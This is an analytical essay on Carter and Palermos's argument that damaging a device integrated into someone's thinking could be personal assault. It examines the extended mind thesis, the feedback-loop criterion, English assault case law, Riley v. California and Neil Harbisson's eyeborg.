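# Carter and Palermos on whether damaging someone's device can be personal assault

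## Assault, property and the extended mind before 2016

Extended personal assault is a proposed category of wrong in which someone assaults a person by damaging a device the person thinks with, without touching the person's body. J. Adam Carter and S. Orestis Palermos, two philosophers at the University of Edinburgh, made the case for it in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016). They imagine someone deliberately wrecking the laptop on which you organise your life, corrupting your appointments, contacts, research notes and reminders. The law ordinarily treats a wrecked laptop as property damage, but the question is whether the wrong is done to your property or to you.

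Many people would say that damage to their device feels more like an injury to themselves than a loss of property, but that feeling is little evidence of assault. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal philosopher John Danaher tells an invented story about a virus that destroys a laptop after nearly ten years of daily use, leaving its owner feeling that he has lost part of himself. People also grieve over lost wedding rings, yet nobody concludes that a burglar who takes a ring has assaulted its owner. Showing that damage to a laptop is assault requires an account of what assault is and some reason to think that a laptop could count as part of a person.

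### Offences against the person and against property

English criminal law distinguishes assault from battery, though everyday speech uses "assault" for almost any physical attack. A person commits assault, in the narrow sense, by intentionally or recklessly causing someone else to apprehend immediate unlawful violence. Battery is the intentional or reckless application of unlawful force to another person. *Key Differences Between the Various Types of Assaults* (2021), a table of the offences by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, gives both definitions. A raised fist can be an assault, and the punch that follows is a battery. Neither offence requires an injury, so a shove that leaves no mark can be a battery. More serious offences, such as wounding, depend on harm to the body. Wounding means breaking the layers of the skin.

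Damaging property is a separate offence, called criminal damage in England. A person commits it by destroying or damaging something that belongs to another person, without lawful excuse, while intending the damage or being reckless about it. The same hammer blow is an offence against the person if it lands on a hand and against property if it lands on the laptop beside it. Carter and Palermos use "assault" loosely to mean actual or intended force against another person without consent, and most of what they discuss would be battery under English law.

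The law separates assault from property damage because people do not relate to their bodies in quite the way they relate to their possessions. An owner can sell, give away or replace a possession, and money can often make up for its loss. Carter and Palermos trace the special status of assault to bodily integrity, the freedom from having others interfere with one's body, which they consider central to self-ownership and personal autonomy. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes self-ownership as giving each person full and exclusive rights of control over himself and his powers. Personal autonomy is the capacity to run one's life by one's own values. Lawyers have argued at length about intent in assault cases but much less about where the person ends, since the skin has seemed an obvious boundary. But Cohen's definition includes a person's powers, and a power such as remembering might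 depend on more than the body.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that the mind can extend beyond the skull comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*. They begin with the computer game Tetris, where a player fits falling shapes into slots and can turn a shape either in imagination or on the screen by pressing a button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits at all, so pressing it is part of working out the problem. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button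 differently, because appealing to the skull assumes that the mind ends there, which is the point in dispute.

They conclude that objects outside the body can, under certain conditions, be literal parts of a person's cognitive processes. This is the hypothesis of extended cognition. They then go further and argue that mental states such as beliefs can lie partly in outside objects, which is known as the extended mind thesis.

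Clark and Chalmers illustrate the further claim with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto hears about the same exhibition, finds "53rd Street" in his notebook, and goes. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. On their view, a physically identical twin of Otto with "51st Street" in his notebook would have a different belief about where the museum is.

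The extended mind thesis draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. A functionalist can accept that a creature with a very different body shares our beliefs if its inner states play the same roles. If the material doesn't matter, it is hard to see why a mental state would have to be inside the head.

An obvious objection is that someone could take Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that this mere possibility does not mean she lacks the belief. For the notebook's entries to count as beliefs, Otto must consult it constantly, have easy access to its contents and trust them automatically. He also endorsed each entry earlier, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into the notebook.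 Near the end, they remark that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. They make this point in one sentence and do not discuss how a court should treat it.

### Extended or embedded

The main rival view, embedded cognition, accepts nearly everything in these stories except the conclusion. It holds that outside objects aid and influence thinking without being parts of it. Markič (2017), in *Extended Cognition*, quotes the philosopher Robert Rupert's version, on which cognitive processes depend "very heavily, in hitherto unexpected ways" on outside props while staying within the organism. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa give the best-known argument against inferring that an object is part of a process because the process depends on it. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle drive its contraction, they observe, but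 the cells' release of chemicals is not part of the contraction.

A long multiplication shows how little the two camps disagree about the observable facts. Take 467 × 35, the sum that Danaher works through on Philosophical Disquisitions. Few people can do it in their heads. With pen and paper it goes like this:

| Read off the page | Worked out in the head | Written on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 5, and a carried 3 |
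| 6, 5 and the carried 3 | 30 + 3 = 33 | 3, and a carried 3 |
| 4, 5 and the carried 3 | 20 + 3 = 23 | 23, which completes 2,335 |
| 7 and 3 | 7 × 3 = 21 | a 0 to hold the units place, then 1, and a carried 2 |
| 6, 3 and the carried 2 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 0, and a carried 2 |
| 4, 3 and the carried 2 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 14, which completes 14,010 |
| 2,335 and 14,010 | addition, column by column | 16,345 |

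A schoolchild could do every step in the middle column. The page holds everything else, and the person uses what they wrote in one row to work out the next. If someone took the paper away after the third row, most people would have to start again. A defender of embedded cognition sees seven small pieces of mental arithmetic with some looking and writing in between, while a defender of extended cognition sees one multiplication spread over brain, hand and page.

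Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, think that evidence cannot currently decide between embedded and extended cognition, because both views include outside objects in their explanations and differ only over whether to call those objects cognitive. Michael Wheeler, in lecture slides from 2013, treats embedded cognition as the default and puts the burden of proof on defenders of extended cognition. The choice between the two views matters a good deal for the wrecked laptop. If the laptop is only a very good aid, its owner has lost equipment, and any wrong to the owner's person will need some other basis.

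### The feedback-loop criterion

The extended view lacked a principled way to tell a part of a cognitive process from an aid to it. In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, which appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2014, Palermos (2013) proposed that a device is part of a cognitive process if and only if user and device continuously affect each other during the task.

The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. Let *x* be the state of the person and *y* the state of the device. The two are coupled when the rate at which each one changes depends on the other:

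*dx/dt = f(x, y)* and *dy/dt = g(x, y)*

If *x* drops out of the second equation, the device still affects the person but the person no longer affects the device, and the loop is broken. Carter and Palermos call the two-way case non-linear and the one-way case linear. This usage is loose, since two-way equations can be linear in the mathematical sense. Palermos also warns that talk of non-linearity has led philosophers to wrong conclusions about what belongs to a mind. The criterion depends on mutual influence.

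Palermos gives two reasons for treating a coupled pair as a single system, both of which Markič quotes. First, the interaction produces properties that belong to the whole and to neither part alone. Second, the parts influence each other so densely that nobody can divide the pair into two systems with distinct inputs and outputs passing between them. Carter and Palermos illustrate the criterion with an astronomer looking for a satellite. The astronomer moves the telescope and adjusts the lenses, and the resulting change in the shapes in view prompts the next adjustment, until the satellite comes into sight. Neither the astronomer nor the telescope could have detected the satellite alone. Nobody could list in advance what the telescope would show, because that depends at every moment on what the astronomer has just done.

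Long multiplication is a harder case for the second reason. Carter and Palermos count pen and paper as a genuine extension when someone uses them to solve complex mathematical problems, but each row of the table above separates what goes into the head from what comes out. They could answer that the two columns make no sense apart because each input is the person's own earlier output. That seems fair, but it suggests that the second reason is a matter of degree.

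A harder objection is that the two reasons support the existence of a joint system more directly than they support the claim that every part of it is cognitive. As Cassinadri and Fasoli describe it, embedded cognition already allows for intense feedback loops between brain and device. Its defenders can therefore grant that astronomer and telescope form one system and still call it a hybrid in which only the astronomer's part is cognitive. To fill this gap, Markič, who thinks the criterion succeeds, identifies the system by the process it carries out, then asks whether we would intuitively call that process cognitive. Someone who shares Rupert's view may not have that intuition about the telescope.

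The criterion sorts cases clearly. A blind person's cane meets it because each sweep brings back resistance from the ground, which shapes the next sweep. A shopping list fails, as do friends' phone numbers stored on a SIM card. The shopper wrote the list, but in the shop the influence runs only from the list to the shopper. Carter and Palermos class these cases as embedded cognition, and deny that we remember a stored number as we remember one learned by heart. The same phone can therefore meet the criterion for one task and fail it for another.

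Otto is the most famous example of an extended mind, but he is close to that line and may not qualify. If he writes an address down once and looks it up a week later, the notebook works like a shopping list. Carter and Palermos suggest that it would qualify if he kept it open all the time, going back and forth over its pages and noting almost every detail that a healthy memory would register. Markič agrees that the answer depends on how we imagine him using it, and suspects that real cases need much faster loops than turning pages allows.

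Palermos accepts losses of this kind to avoid cognitive bloat, the objection that a theory of extended cognition counts far too many objects as parts of the mind. Many things are trusted, easy to access and constantly used. Clark and Chalmers themselves consider that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might store one's beliefs about one's favourite meals, and they rule out the Internet only for people who are not unusually reliant on it. By the same standards, a telephone directory service would count as part of the mind of anyone who rang it often enough and believed the answers. It fails the feedback-loop criterion however much the caller trusts it, because the caller's thinking doesn't alter the directory during the call.

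The philosopher Richard Heersmink had proposed a graded alternative, which scores a person's relation to an object on dimensions such as trust, durability and the flow of information. Carter and Palermos find it interesting but reject it because deciding whether damage to property is assault requires a clear and strict condition. Their own condition is strict about one-way aids but generous towards anything a person actively works with, even a pencil used for a single sum. Ruiz Rivera later objected that the argument for extended assault itself leads to bloat.

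### The 2014 talk

Carter and Palermos presented the idea publicly well before the paper appeared. The programme of the University of Edinburgh's *IT Futures* (2014) conference lists their half-hour talk alongside one on the hazards of geographic information and keynotes about surveillance and how safe data needs to be. In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, a notice with the abstract of the talk, Palermos (2015) describes the ethical side of extended cognition as largely overlooked and asks whether having one's gadgets compromised could, in certain conditions, be a personal assault "on a par with compromising a part of our biological cognitive systems".

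## The 2016 argument that damaging a device can be assault

The argument for extended assault, as Carter and Palermos set it out, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intentionally harming "a part of a person which is responsible for her mental and other faculties" is personal assault.
2. External objects can partly constitute our mental faculties, as long as they "have been appropriately integrated into our overall cognitive system".
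3. So intentionally compromising an integrated device "plausibly qualifies as a case of personal assault".

Carter and Palermos present the claim about assault as a definition and take the claim about devices from the hypothesis of extended cognition. They do not try to settle whether that hypothesis is true. They argue that if it is true, and if assault is what they say it is, then law and ethics should allow for extended personal assault. Someone who prefers embedded cognition can accept this conditional and still regard the wrecked laptop as mere property. A reader who accepts the conditional and the definition, but finds it absurd that breaking a laptop could be assault, has a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

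Carter and Palermos vary in how strongly they state their conclusion. The strongest wording is in the abstract of the journal version, *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016). It says that, to the extent that the hypothesis is correct, legal and ethical thinking "must be updated". In the body of the paper, theory and practice "should be prepared" to include such damage within assault. The closing remarks present extended assault as an early idea that is "at least worthy of serious consideration", and they deny that accepting the argument should be the way forward. Carter and Palermos should be held to the cautious version, since they do not defend the hypothesis.

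### What the court decided in Chan-Fook

The definition of assault comes largely from two sentences in the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993). In May 1991 a French student, Sidney Martins, was lodging with a family in London when the daughter's engagement ring went missing. The household suspected him without evidence. The daughter's fiancé, Mike Chan Fook, interrogated him aggressively, dragged him upstairs and locked him in his room. Martins tried to escape through the window on knotted bed sheets, fell, and broke his wrist. Martins said Chan Fook had also hit him, which Chan Fook denied.

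The charge was assault occasioning actual bodily harm, under section 47 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861. The prosecution alleged that Chan Fook had bruised Martins, and that even if he had not, Martins's frightened state was itself bodily harm. It did not rely on the injuries from the fall. The trial judge told the jury that a hysterical or nervous condition could count as bodily harm, and the jury convicted Chan Fook.

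The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Justice Hobhouse held that bodily harm is not limited to skin, flesh and bones, because the body includes the organs, the nervous system and the brain. Psychiatric injury can therefore be bodily harm if expert evidence establishes it, but fear, distress and panic cannot. No expert had given evidence about Martins's state of mind.

Hobhouse first lists biological parts, then adds that bodily injury may include injury to "those parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos give this addition a functionalist reading, on which one harms a person by harming whatever realises her faculties, and that might turn out not to be biological.

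The wording does little to support their argument. "Those parts" refers back to the list, and Hobhouse introduces the sentence with "therefore", as a consequence of what he has just said about organs and brains. Having a certain function picks out some parts of the body but does not determine what belongs to the body. Carter and Palermos replace "parts of his body" with "a part of a person", and a laptop can qualify only with that change. The court recognised a further kind of harm but did not change what counts as part of the victim.

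Carter and Palermos anticipate a similar objection, that whoever wrote such descriptions could not have imagined a person made of anything but biology. They answer that functionalism is on the rise and that wearable technology is blurring the line between people and their devices. There is a better answer in English law. *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997), decided by the House of Lords, concerned two men who had harassed women, partly through silent telephone calls, and made them psychiatrically ill. Lord Steyn approved Chan-Fook and held that it does not matter what the drafters of the 1861 Act had in mind. The Act is "always speaking", so courts read its words in the light of current science.

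The High Court's *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Michael Ross Smith* (2006) helps Carter and Palermos a little more. Smith had cut off his former partner's ponytail with kitchen scissors, and his lawyer argued that hair above the scalp is dead tissue, which nobody can harm. Sir Igor Judge replied that Hobhouse's list of body parts did not exclude others, and that hair is part of the body while it is attached to it. On this reasoning, a part of the body need not be alive, but it must be attached, and a laptop isn't. Cassinadri and Fasoli held that current evidence cannot decide between extended and embedded cognition. If they are right, a court would find no answer in current science.

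A separate difficulty is that bodily harm does not make an act an assault. Hobhouse describes it as an element that aggravates an assault, so there must already be an assault. The silent telephone calls damaged the women's mental health, but Lord Steyn still refused to call them battery, and they could be assault only if the women feared immediate violence. The argument's definition is therefore wrong as a statement of English law, though it might still work as a proposal about the moral idea of assault. Lord Steyn's judgment also upheld a conviction for inflicting grievous bodily harm without any force to the body. If a court ever accepted that an integrated device was part of someone's body, that offence would suit a malware attack better than assault would.

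Danaher (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Possibility of Extended Assault*, makes the related criticism that the English offences centre on the body, so moving away from it would take a considerable conceptual shift. He also sees some room for the argument in the law's recognition of mental illness, since tampering with someone's possessions could cause mental distress. But distress alone is not enough after Chan-Fook. A victim who became psychiatrically ill would have suffered harm to the brain, and a prosecutor could argue that without relying on extended cognition.

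### Cohen and Taylor

Carter and Palermos take a wider idea of the person from political philosophy. G. A. Cohen's definition of self-ownership includes a person's powers, and they infer that force against a person includes force against whatever underlies those powers. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom and Equality*, the book they quote, Cohen (1995) states a libertarian principle that he goes on to criticise, which matters little if they only want the concept. But the concept concerns who has a claim on a person's labour, and under it a self-owner owes nobody a service he has not agreed to provide. A carpenter can own his powers in this sense without his hammer being part of him, even though he can't do much carpentry without it.

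Carter and Palermos also quote Charles Taylor as writing that we are "constituted by factors that lie beyond our reflective control". John Christman wrote that sentence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, citing Taylor for the idea. Christman is referring to language, culture and social relations. Carter and Palermos acknowledge in a note that the sentence mentions only what is outside a person's control, and they rely on Taylor's other work for the claim that what makes up a person can lie outside the organism. Language is still an awkward example for them. If language helps to constitute a person, that role can't be enough to make something a target of assault. Otherwise, a government that suppressed a language would be assaulting everyone who spoke it.

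Danaher accepts that leading philosophical accounts of personhood do not rule out extended assault. That seems right, but a definition of assault also needs positive reasons to support it.

### From faculties to persons

The claim about devices goes slightly further than the hypothesis behind it. The hypothesis is about cognitive processes, such as working out one multiplication, while the claim extends to faculties such as memory, which people keep while they are asleep. On the feedback-loop criterion, a laptop is part of a process only while it and its user are affecting each other, so it is unclear whether smashing it overnight would be assault. Carter and Palermos could answer that a closed laptop belongs to a faculty in the way that closed eyes belong to sight. This is sensible, but it loosens the criterion from actual interaction to readiness to interact, which a paper notebook in a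 drawer also has to some degree.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the definition of assault covers harm to part of a person, whereas the claim about devices shows only that a laptop can be part of a faculty. An anonymous referee asked whether cognitive extension implies extended personhood, the view that persons can extend into their devices. Some philosophers, including Lynne Rudder Baker, reject that step. Carter and Palermos reply that they do not need it. They say assault extends to devices because "the mental faculties that constitute one's person are extended", so they need to show only that faculties can extend.

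This argument seems to commit Carter and Palermos to extended personhood. If a person's faculties constitute the person, and the laptop partly constitutes the faculties, then the laptop partly constitutes the person. They could avoid this conclusion by dropping the words "a part of a person" from the definition, so that harm to anything that partly constitutes a faculty would be assault. But then the definition would lose what plausibility it had. A violin and a violinist affect each other continuously while she plays, and one could well say that the violin is part of the playing, but smashing it is still a different kind of wrong from breaking her fingers. Carter and Palermos would probably do better to accept extended personhood and defend it, as they note that Clark, Heersmink and others do.

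Couples, families and work teams can think together, with closer mutual influence than anyone has with a laptop. Another question from a referee is therefore whether, on the faculties-only version, someone who removes one member of such a group has assaulted the others. Carter and Palermos speculate that he has, especially if not everyone agreed to the break-up. As partial evidence, they mention that the law makes consensual divorce easier than contested divorce. This evidence is thin, because a legal system can have many other reasons for that difference. Their answer also implies that a husband who walks out may be assaulting his wife, which most people will take as a reason to doubt the definition.

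### Two laptops

To show how a jury might decide a case, Carter and Palermos describe two people who install the same application, in which a hacker has planted malware. The malware ruins both laptops. One laptop is brand new, and the infected application was among the first its owner installed. The other owner has had his for a couple of years. He has rearranged the folders, set up shortcuts and notifications, chosen default programs and adjusted the mousepad, perhaps spending more time on this than he spends at the gym. Carter and Palermos conclude that he is the victim of a personal assault and the owner of the new laptop is not.

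The hacker did the same thing to both victims, with the same intention, and probably knew nothing about either of them. It isn't absurd in itself for the same act to be treated differently. A shove can leave one person unmarked and break another's hip, and the law may treat the second case more seriously. With the laptops, though, whether there was an offence against a person at all depends on the victim's history. There is also a problem with intention. If someone fires at a coat hanging on a door, unaware that a man is standing inside it, he intends to hit the coat but not to harm a person. The argument's definition requires intentional harm, and the hacker seems much like the gunman unless he knew that some of his victims would have integrated devices.

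English law is more flexible here, because recklessness can be enough for assault. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Santa-Bermudez* (2003), a man told a police officer who was about to search him that he had nothing sharp on him, and a needle then injured her. The High Court held that creating a danger in this way can supply the physical element of an assault, but the prosecution must still prove intention or recklessness. Planting malware creates a danger in a similar way. A hacker who spreads it widely will usually realise that it will reach people who work closely with their laptops, and he presumably doesn't need a view on extended cognition to be reckless about them. Carter and Palermos could therefore keep their verdict by adding recklessness to the definition.

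Their contrast between the two owners is harder to defend, because customising a laptop is not the same as interacting with it continuously. If the owner of the new laptop spends the first evening drafting a difficult letter on the default settings, the typing, rereading and revising form the kind of feedback loop the criterion describes. The other owner's ad-blocker exemption, set two years ago, works without any further interaction, rather like an item on a shopping list. Carter and Palermos say in a note that continuous mutual interaction is the only necessary and sufficient condition. They treat individualisation, one of the dimensions on Heersmink's graded scale, as at most a usual precondition for such interaction.

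Carter and Palermos can still say that two years of adjustments are good evidence of fluent interaction, and they do call the adjustments an "indication" of an extended system. But the jury should then ask how each owner was using the laptop. If the owner of the new laptop had spent one evening drafting on it, that owner might be a victim of assault too. The contrast holds only if that owner had not yet used the laptop to think with.

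Danaher's main worry is how common assault would become. If pen and paper can belong to a cognitive system, then snatching them from someone halfway through a sum may be assault, which he finds counterintuitive. He partly defends the argument by pointing out that minor batteries already happen all the time but rarely reach court, because victims ignore them, the authorities don't pursue them, and everyday bumps on a crowded train don't count as unlawful force. Similar reasons could keep pencil-snatching out of court, but they would not make it any easier to believe that taking a pencil is the same kind of wrong as punching someone.

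### Pain, replacement and back-ups

A referee suggested that damaging a laptop differs from injuring a person's body because a laptop feels no pain. Assault is special, on this view, partly because people are sentient and bodily injuries normally hurt them. Removing the difference would require arguing that consciousness itself extends into devices, a view that Clark, for one, has argued against. Carter and Palermos instead deny that pain is essential to assault, because sexual crimes against unconscious victims are clearly assault, whatever the victims feel at the time.

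This reply doesn't depend on any prediction about technology, and English law supports it. In the ponytail case, the High Court said that physical pain is not necessary for assault occasioning actual bodily harm. The unconscious victim still has a living body that someone has violated, so that example leaves open whether damaging something that could never feel anything can be assault. Hair cannot feel anything, so it is closer to the example Carter and Palermos need, but it is also attached to the victim. The remaining objection concerns the body rather than pain.

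Carter and Palermos returned to replaceability, and also discussed pain, in an interview with Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). The objection is that devices can't be parts of a person because their owners can buy new ones. Carter and Palermos reply that, by the same reasoning, causing someone to lose a leg would be property damage rather than assault once bionic limbs work as well as natural ones. Danaher, who finds the objection intuitively appealing, gives much the same answer and adds that some people customise their devices so heavily that no equivalent exists.

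The bionic limb reply works even if such limbs are never built, because imagining them is enough to show that a replaceable part can still be a part. Existing law supports this, since bodily harm need not be permanent and can include cutting off a ponytail, which grows back. Replaceability is therefore no reason to exclude devices, but the reply gives no positive reason to include them. An opponent can say that cutting off a leg is assault because the leg belongs to a living body, however good the replacements are.

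A more careful opponent will object that software can be backed up but bodies cannot. Muscle memory, for example, depends on physical changes that continually feed back into the nervous system and cannot be copied. Carter and Palermos reply that they expect future devices to have responsive physical features that adapt to each user and that no factory could reproduce. They also point out that integrating a device rewires the user's brain. So repairing the damage will mean restoring the whole system of person and device, through a "technotherapy" that could be as long and distressing as physiotherapy after an accident.

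The reply about physical features is explicitly a prediction. The reply about the brain depends on the same prediction, even though people's brains already change as they learn to use things. If a back-up restores a laptop exactly, its owner's habits will fit it as well as they did before, so no retraining is needed. Technotherapy is necessary only when the old device can't be restored. Carter and Palermos admit that in 2016 most people could have a new laptop running like the old one within a few hours, and this is still largely true of ordinary laptops ten years later.

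They concede that where a back-up exists, we might stop worrying, for now, about whether damage to the hardware is assault. This is hard to reconcile with the bionic limb example. If a leg can be part of a person even though it is easy to replace, the same should hold for a laptop that is easy to restore. It would be more consistent to say that a back-up makes the assault less serious, as a bruise is less serious than a fracture, though this would increase the number of trivial assaults, which already troubles Danaher. They also argue that a back-up only moves the problem online, because someone can attack the account that holds the copy.

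## Court cases, wearable devices and criminal law, 2014 to 2017

Carter and Palermos test their argument on two real cases, an American ruling on phone searches and the story of a colour-blind artist who wears an antenna. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher calls both trials, but in Carter and Palermos's account, the artist's story is about a passport office and a scuffle with the police.

### Riley v. California

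A police officer in California stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and learned that his licence was suspended. Police impounded the car, found two handguns under the bonnet and arrested him. An officer took a smartphone from his pocket, and about two hours later a detective searched it for evidence of gang activity. It held photographs of Riley in front of a car that police linked to a recent shooting. A court convicted him over the shooting and sentenced him to 15 years to life. These facts come from the Supreme Court's opinion, reprinted in full in Justia's *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2014), a filing from another privacy case.

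American police generally need a warrant to search for evidence, but an old exception lets them search a person they arrest and the area within that person's reach, to keep the person from grabbing a weapon or destroying evidence. In 1973 the Supreme Court applied the exception to a crumpled cigarette packet in a man's coat, which held 14 capsules of heroin. The federal government later argued that searching a phone was no different from searching a wallet or a purse. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this was like equating a ride on horseback with a flight to the moon. The justices ruled unanimously that police must generally get a warrant before they search the data on an arrested person's phone.

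The Court reasoned that data cannot hurt an officer and that a phone's owner can no longer delete anything from it once the police hold it. It also reasoned that searching a phone would typically expose more than searching a whole house, because a phone holds years of messages, photographs, medical searches and location records. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* sums up the Court's view of phones as "gaping windows" into their users' private lives. The comparison with a house supports an argument about privacy but not one about assault, because ransacking someone's house is a grave intrusion that leaves the person untouched.

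Carter and Palermos put a lot of weight on Roberts's remark that phones are now so much a part of daily life that a visitor from Mars might think them "an important feature of human anatomy". They find clear sympathy with extended cognition in it, and explain the connection with the example of a Martian whose memory is made of silicon. That would still be a memory because it does what ours does, and they suggest that the same reasoning applies to a phone. But the two Martians have little in common, because the philosophers' Martian really has a memory, while Roberts's is mistaken, and his joke depends on readers knowing that phones aren't anatomy. Roberts uses the remark to introduce the question and doesn't return to it.

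The phone's closeness to Riley had counted against him in the California court, which upheld the search under an earlier decision allowing police to search a phone without a warrant if it was "immediately associated" with the person they arrested. The Supreme Court also accepted that officers may seize a phone, take out its battery or seal it in a foil bag that blocks signals, which Roberts recommends as cheap and easy to use. If the phone were part of Riley's memory, switching it off would be a drastic thing to do to him, and one would expect the Court to say so.

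The new rule in *Riley* covers every phone, including the simple flip phone in a companion case, however its owner uses it. Much of the data that worried the Court, such as a log of where someone has been, builds up without any effort from the user and would fail the feedback-loop criterion. Carter and Palermos acknowledge that the case sets no precedent for assault, and call it a precursor. It shows that judges will abandon an old rule when phones make it unreasonable, but not that they are moving towards the view that a phone is part of a person. The ruling protected Riley's own right, which fits better with a remark by the legal scholar Tim Wu, reported by Lawfare, that if we think of a person and a smartphone as one entity, the human part has rights and the phone part has none.

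### The man with the antenna

The British artist Neil Harbisson was born with achromatopsia, a rare condition, and sees only in shades of grey. Since 2004 he has worn the eyeborg, a device that turns colour into sound. He explains in BBC News' *The man who hears colour* that a camera in front of his face detects a colour and a chip at the back of his head converts it into a note, which he hears through the bone. Red sounds between F and F sharp, and violet has the highest note of the visible colours. The constant sound gave him headaches for about five weeks before his brain adapted. The eyeborg seems to meet the feedback-loop criterion comfortably, because turning his head changes the note and the note can guide where he looks next.

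In 2004 the UK passport office told Harbisson to take the eyeborg off for his photograph. He replied that this would be like removing his arm, according to Rooster, and sent letters from his doctor and his university saying that he used it 24 hours a day. The office gave in. Carter and Palermos conclude that it had recognised the eyeborg as part of his body. Harbisson had argued this, but the office may have agreed simply because a passport photograph has to look like its holder, and border officers can more easily recognise a man who never takes off his antenna if the photograph shows it.

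The police incident took place at a demonstration. Harbisson told the BBC that three policemen thought he was filming them, believed he was mocking them when he said he was listening to colours, and tried to pull the camera off his head. Carter and Palermos date this to 2012. Qualcomm (2016) places it in Barcelona in 2011, and adds that the police damaged the antenna and that Harbisson filed a complaint of physical aggression. Pulling at something attached to a man's head applies force to the man, so the incident could be ordinary battery by English standards, without any appeal to extended cognition.

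Carter and Palermos therefore change the story so that the scuffle leaves Harbisson's biological body untouched but damages the eyeborg, turning his scale of colours upside down. Red would sound high and violet low. His favourite colour, aubergine, which he knows as a very high note, would sound much as red used to. They say this would be the same kind of harm, in all relevant respects, as scrambling the colour vision of someone with healthy eyes. In their view, calling it anything less than personal assault would be "bioprejudice", giving too much weight to what a faculty is made of and too little to what it does.

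The comparison with scrambling someone's healthy colour vision is persuasive about how bad the harm would be, but less so about what kind of wrong it is. Scrambling healthy colour vision would normally mean doing something to the eyes or the brain, which is assault whatever the result. Suppose instead that a prankster replaces the lenses in someone's glasses with ones that swap colours. The wearer might be just as confused, but few people would say that merely changing the lenses was assault. Carter and Palermos could insist that it was, since glasses also belong to a loop of looking and adjusting, but they would then be relying on their theory, when the example was meant to provide intuitive support for it.

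Not everyone who resists Carter and Palermos's conclusion favours biological parts over artificial ones. One might hold that a thing becomes part of a person when it is attached to the body, whatever it is made of, so that a titanium hip counts and a laptop doesn't. *Get Your Paws off of My Pixels*, an article on avatars and personal identity, gives an example with two attacks. In one the assailant misses, and in the other he damages only the victim's prosthetic limbs while she is wearing them. Most people will think the second attack worse in kind, although a burglar who took the same limbs from her house would be stealing property.

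Legal writers have reached a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of the mind. In Motherboard's *Is Harm to a Prosthetic Limb Property Damage or Personal Injury?*, Imogen Goold, Cressida Auckland and Hannah Maslen predict that the law would probably treat damage to a prosthetic limb as property damage, and warn that this may be inadequate. But Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018), in *Everyday Cyborgs*, report an argument by Goold and colleagues that damaging an attached prosthesis could be common assault, since that offence requires no bodily injury. No court had tested the question, but on this argument Harbisson could have the protection that Carter and Palermos want for him while damage to a laptop would still be treated as property damage.

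Carter and Palermos's best reply comes from the history of the eyeborg. The version in the paper is fixed to Harbisson's skull, but tn2 describes that as a later development, and in November 2011 Studio 360's *Neil Harbisson, Cyborg* (2011) still described an earpiece. The first version was a webcam, headphones and a computer, and he carried the equipment in a backpack. Smashing that computer would have stopped him from hearing colours as completely as snapping off the antenna would. If smashing it seems like an attack on Harbisson, being fixed to the skull can't be what matters.

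Harbisson's backpack computer supports Carter and Palermos's case for extending assault to cover damage to a portable computer that someone perceives through continuously, and perhaps to a blind person's cane. It has little bearing on a laptop used for writing letters and keeping appointments. Harbisson's computer processed whatever he looked at all day, and he had adapted to it as people adapt to a sense, whereas a laptop is closed much of the time.

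Carter and Palermos expect devices to become smaller and more intimate, and mention Google's plans for a contact lens with a wireless antenna thinner than a hair. But this trend could make their argument less useful. Pulling out a contact lens involves touching the eye, so the ordinary law of battery would already protect the wearer. The argument matters most for devices that an attacker can reach without going near the body, because they sit on a desk or are online.

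### Accounts, back-ups and Apple

Carter and Palermos concede that back-ups make broken hardware matter less, and they worry more about attacks on Google or Apple accounts and on copies in the cloud. They think the arrangement of software and data that makes a laptop fit its owner needs protecting. They also discussed hacking as a form of assault in a 2017 podcast with Danaher on Philosophical Disquisitions.

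In early 2016, while Carter and Palermos were writing, the FBI tried to make Apple break the security of an iPhone in the San Bernardino shooting case. Apple resisted, citing privacy and the First Amendment, and the dispute ended when an unnamed third party found another way in. Carter and Palermos offer Apple a further argument. A tool that breaks the iPhone's security could fall into the wrong hands, and if extended assault is possible, Apple would be exposing its customers to assault as well as loss of property. They add that companies should expect heavier legal duties towards users whose accounts are "part of who we are", and that data in the cloud deserves the same protection as data on a device.

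The argument is about what a criminal might later do with the tool. Reading a phone's contents leaves the phone working as before, so an FBI search would invade privacy without damaging anyone's cognitive system. Companies' duties are also harder to derive than Carter and Palermos suggest, because their definition of assault covers people who intentionally cause harm, and a company with weak security has usually harmed nobody intentionally. Holding it responsible would require a separate duty to protect customers from attack by others. But a company that closes an account because the customer has stopped paying does act intentionally, and if the account is part of the customer, an unpaid bill is not a good enough excuse.

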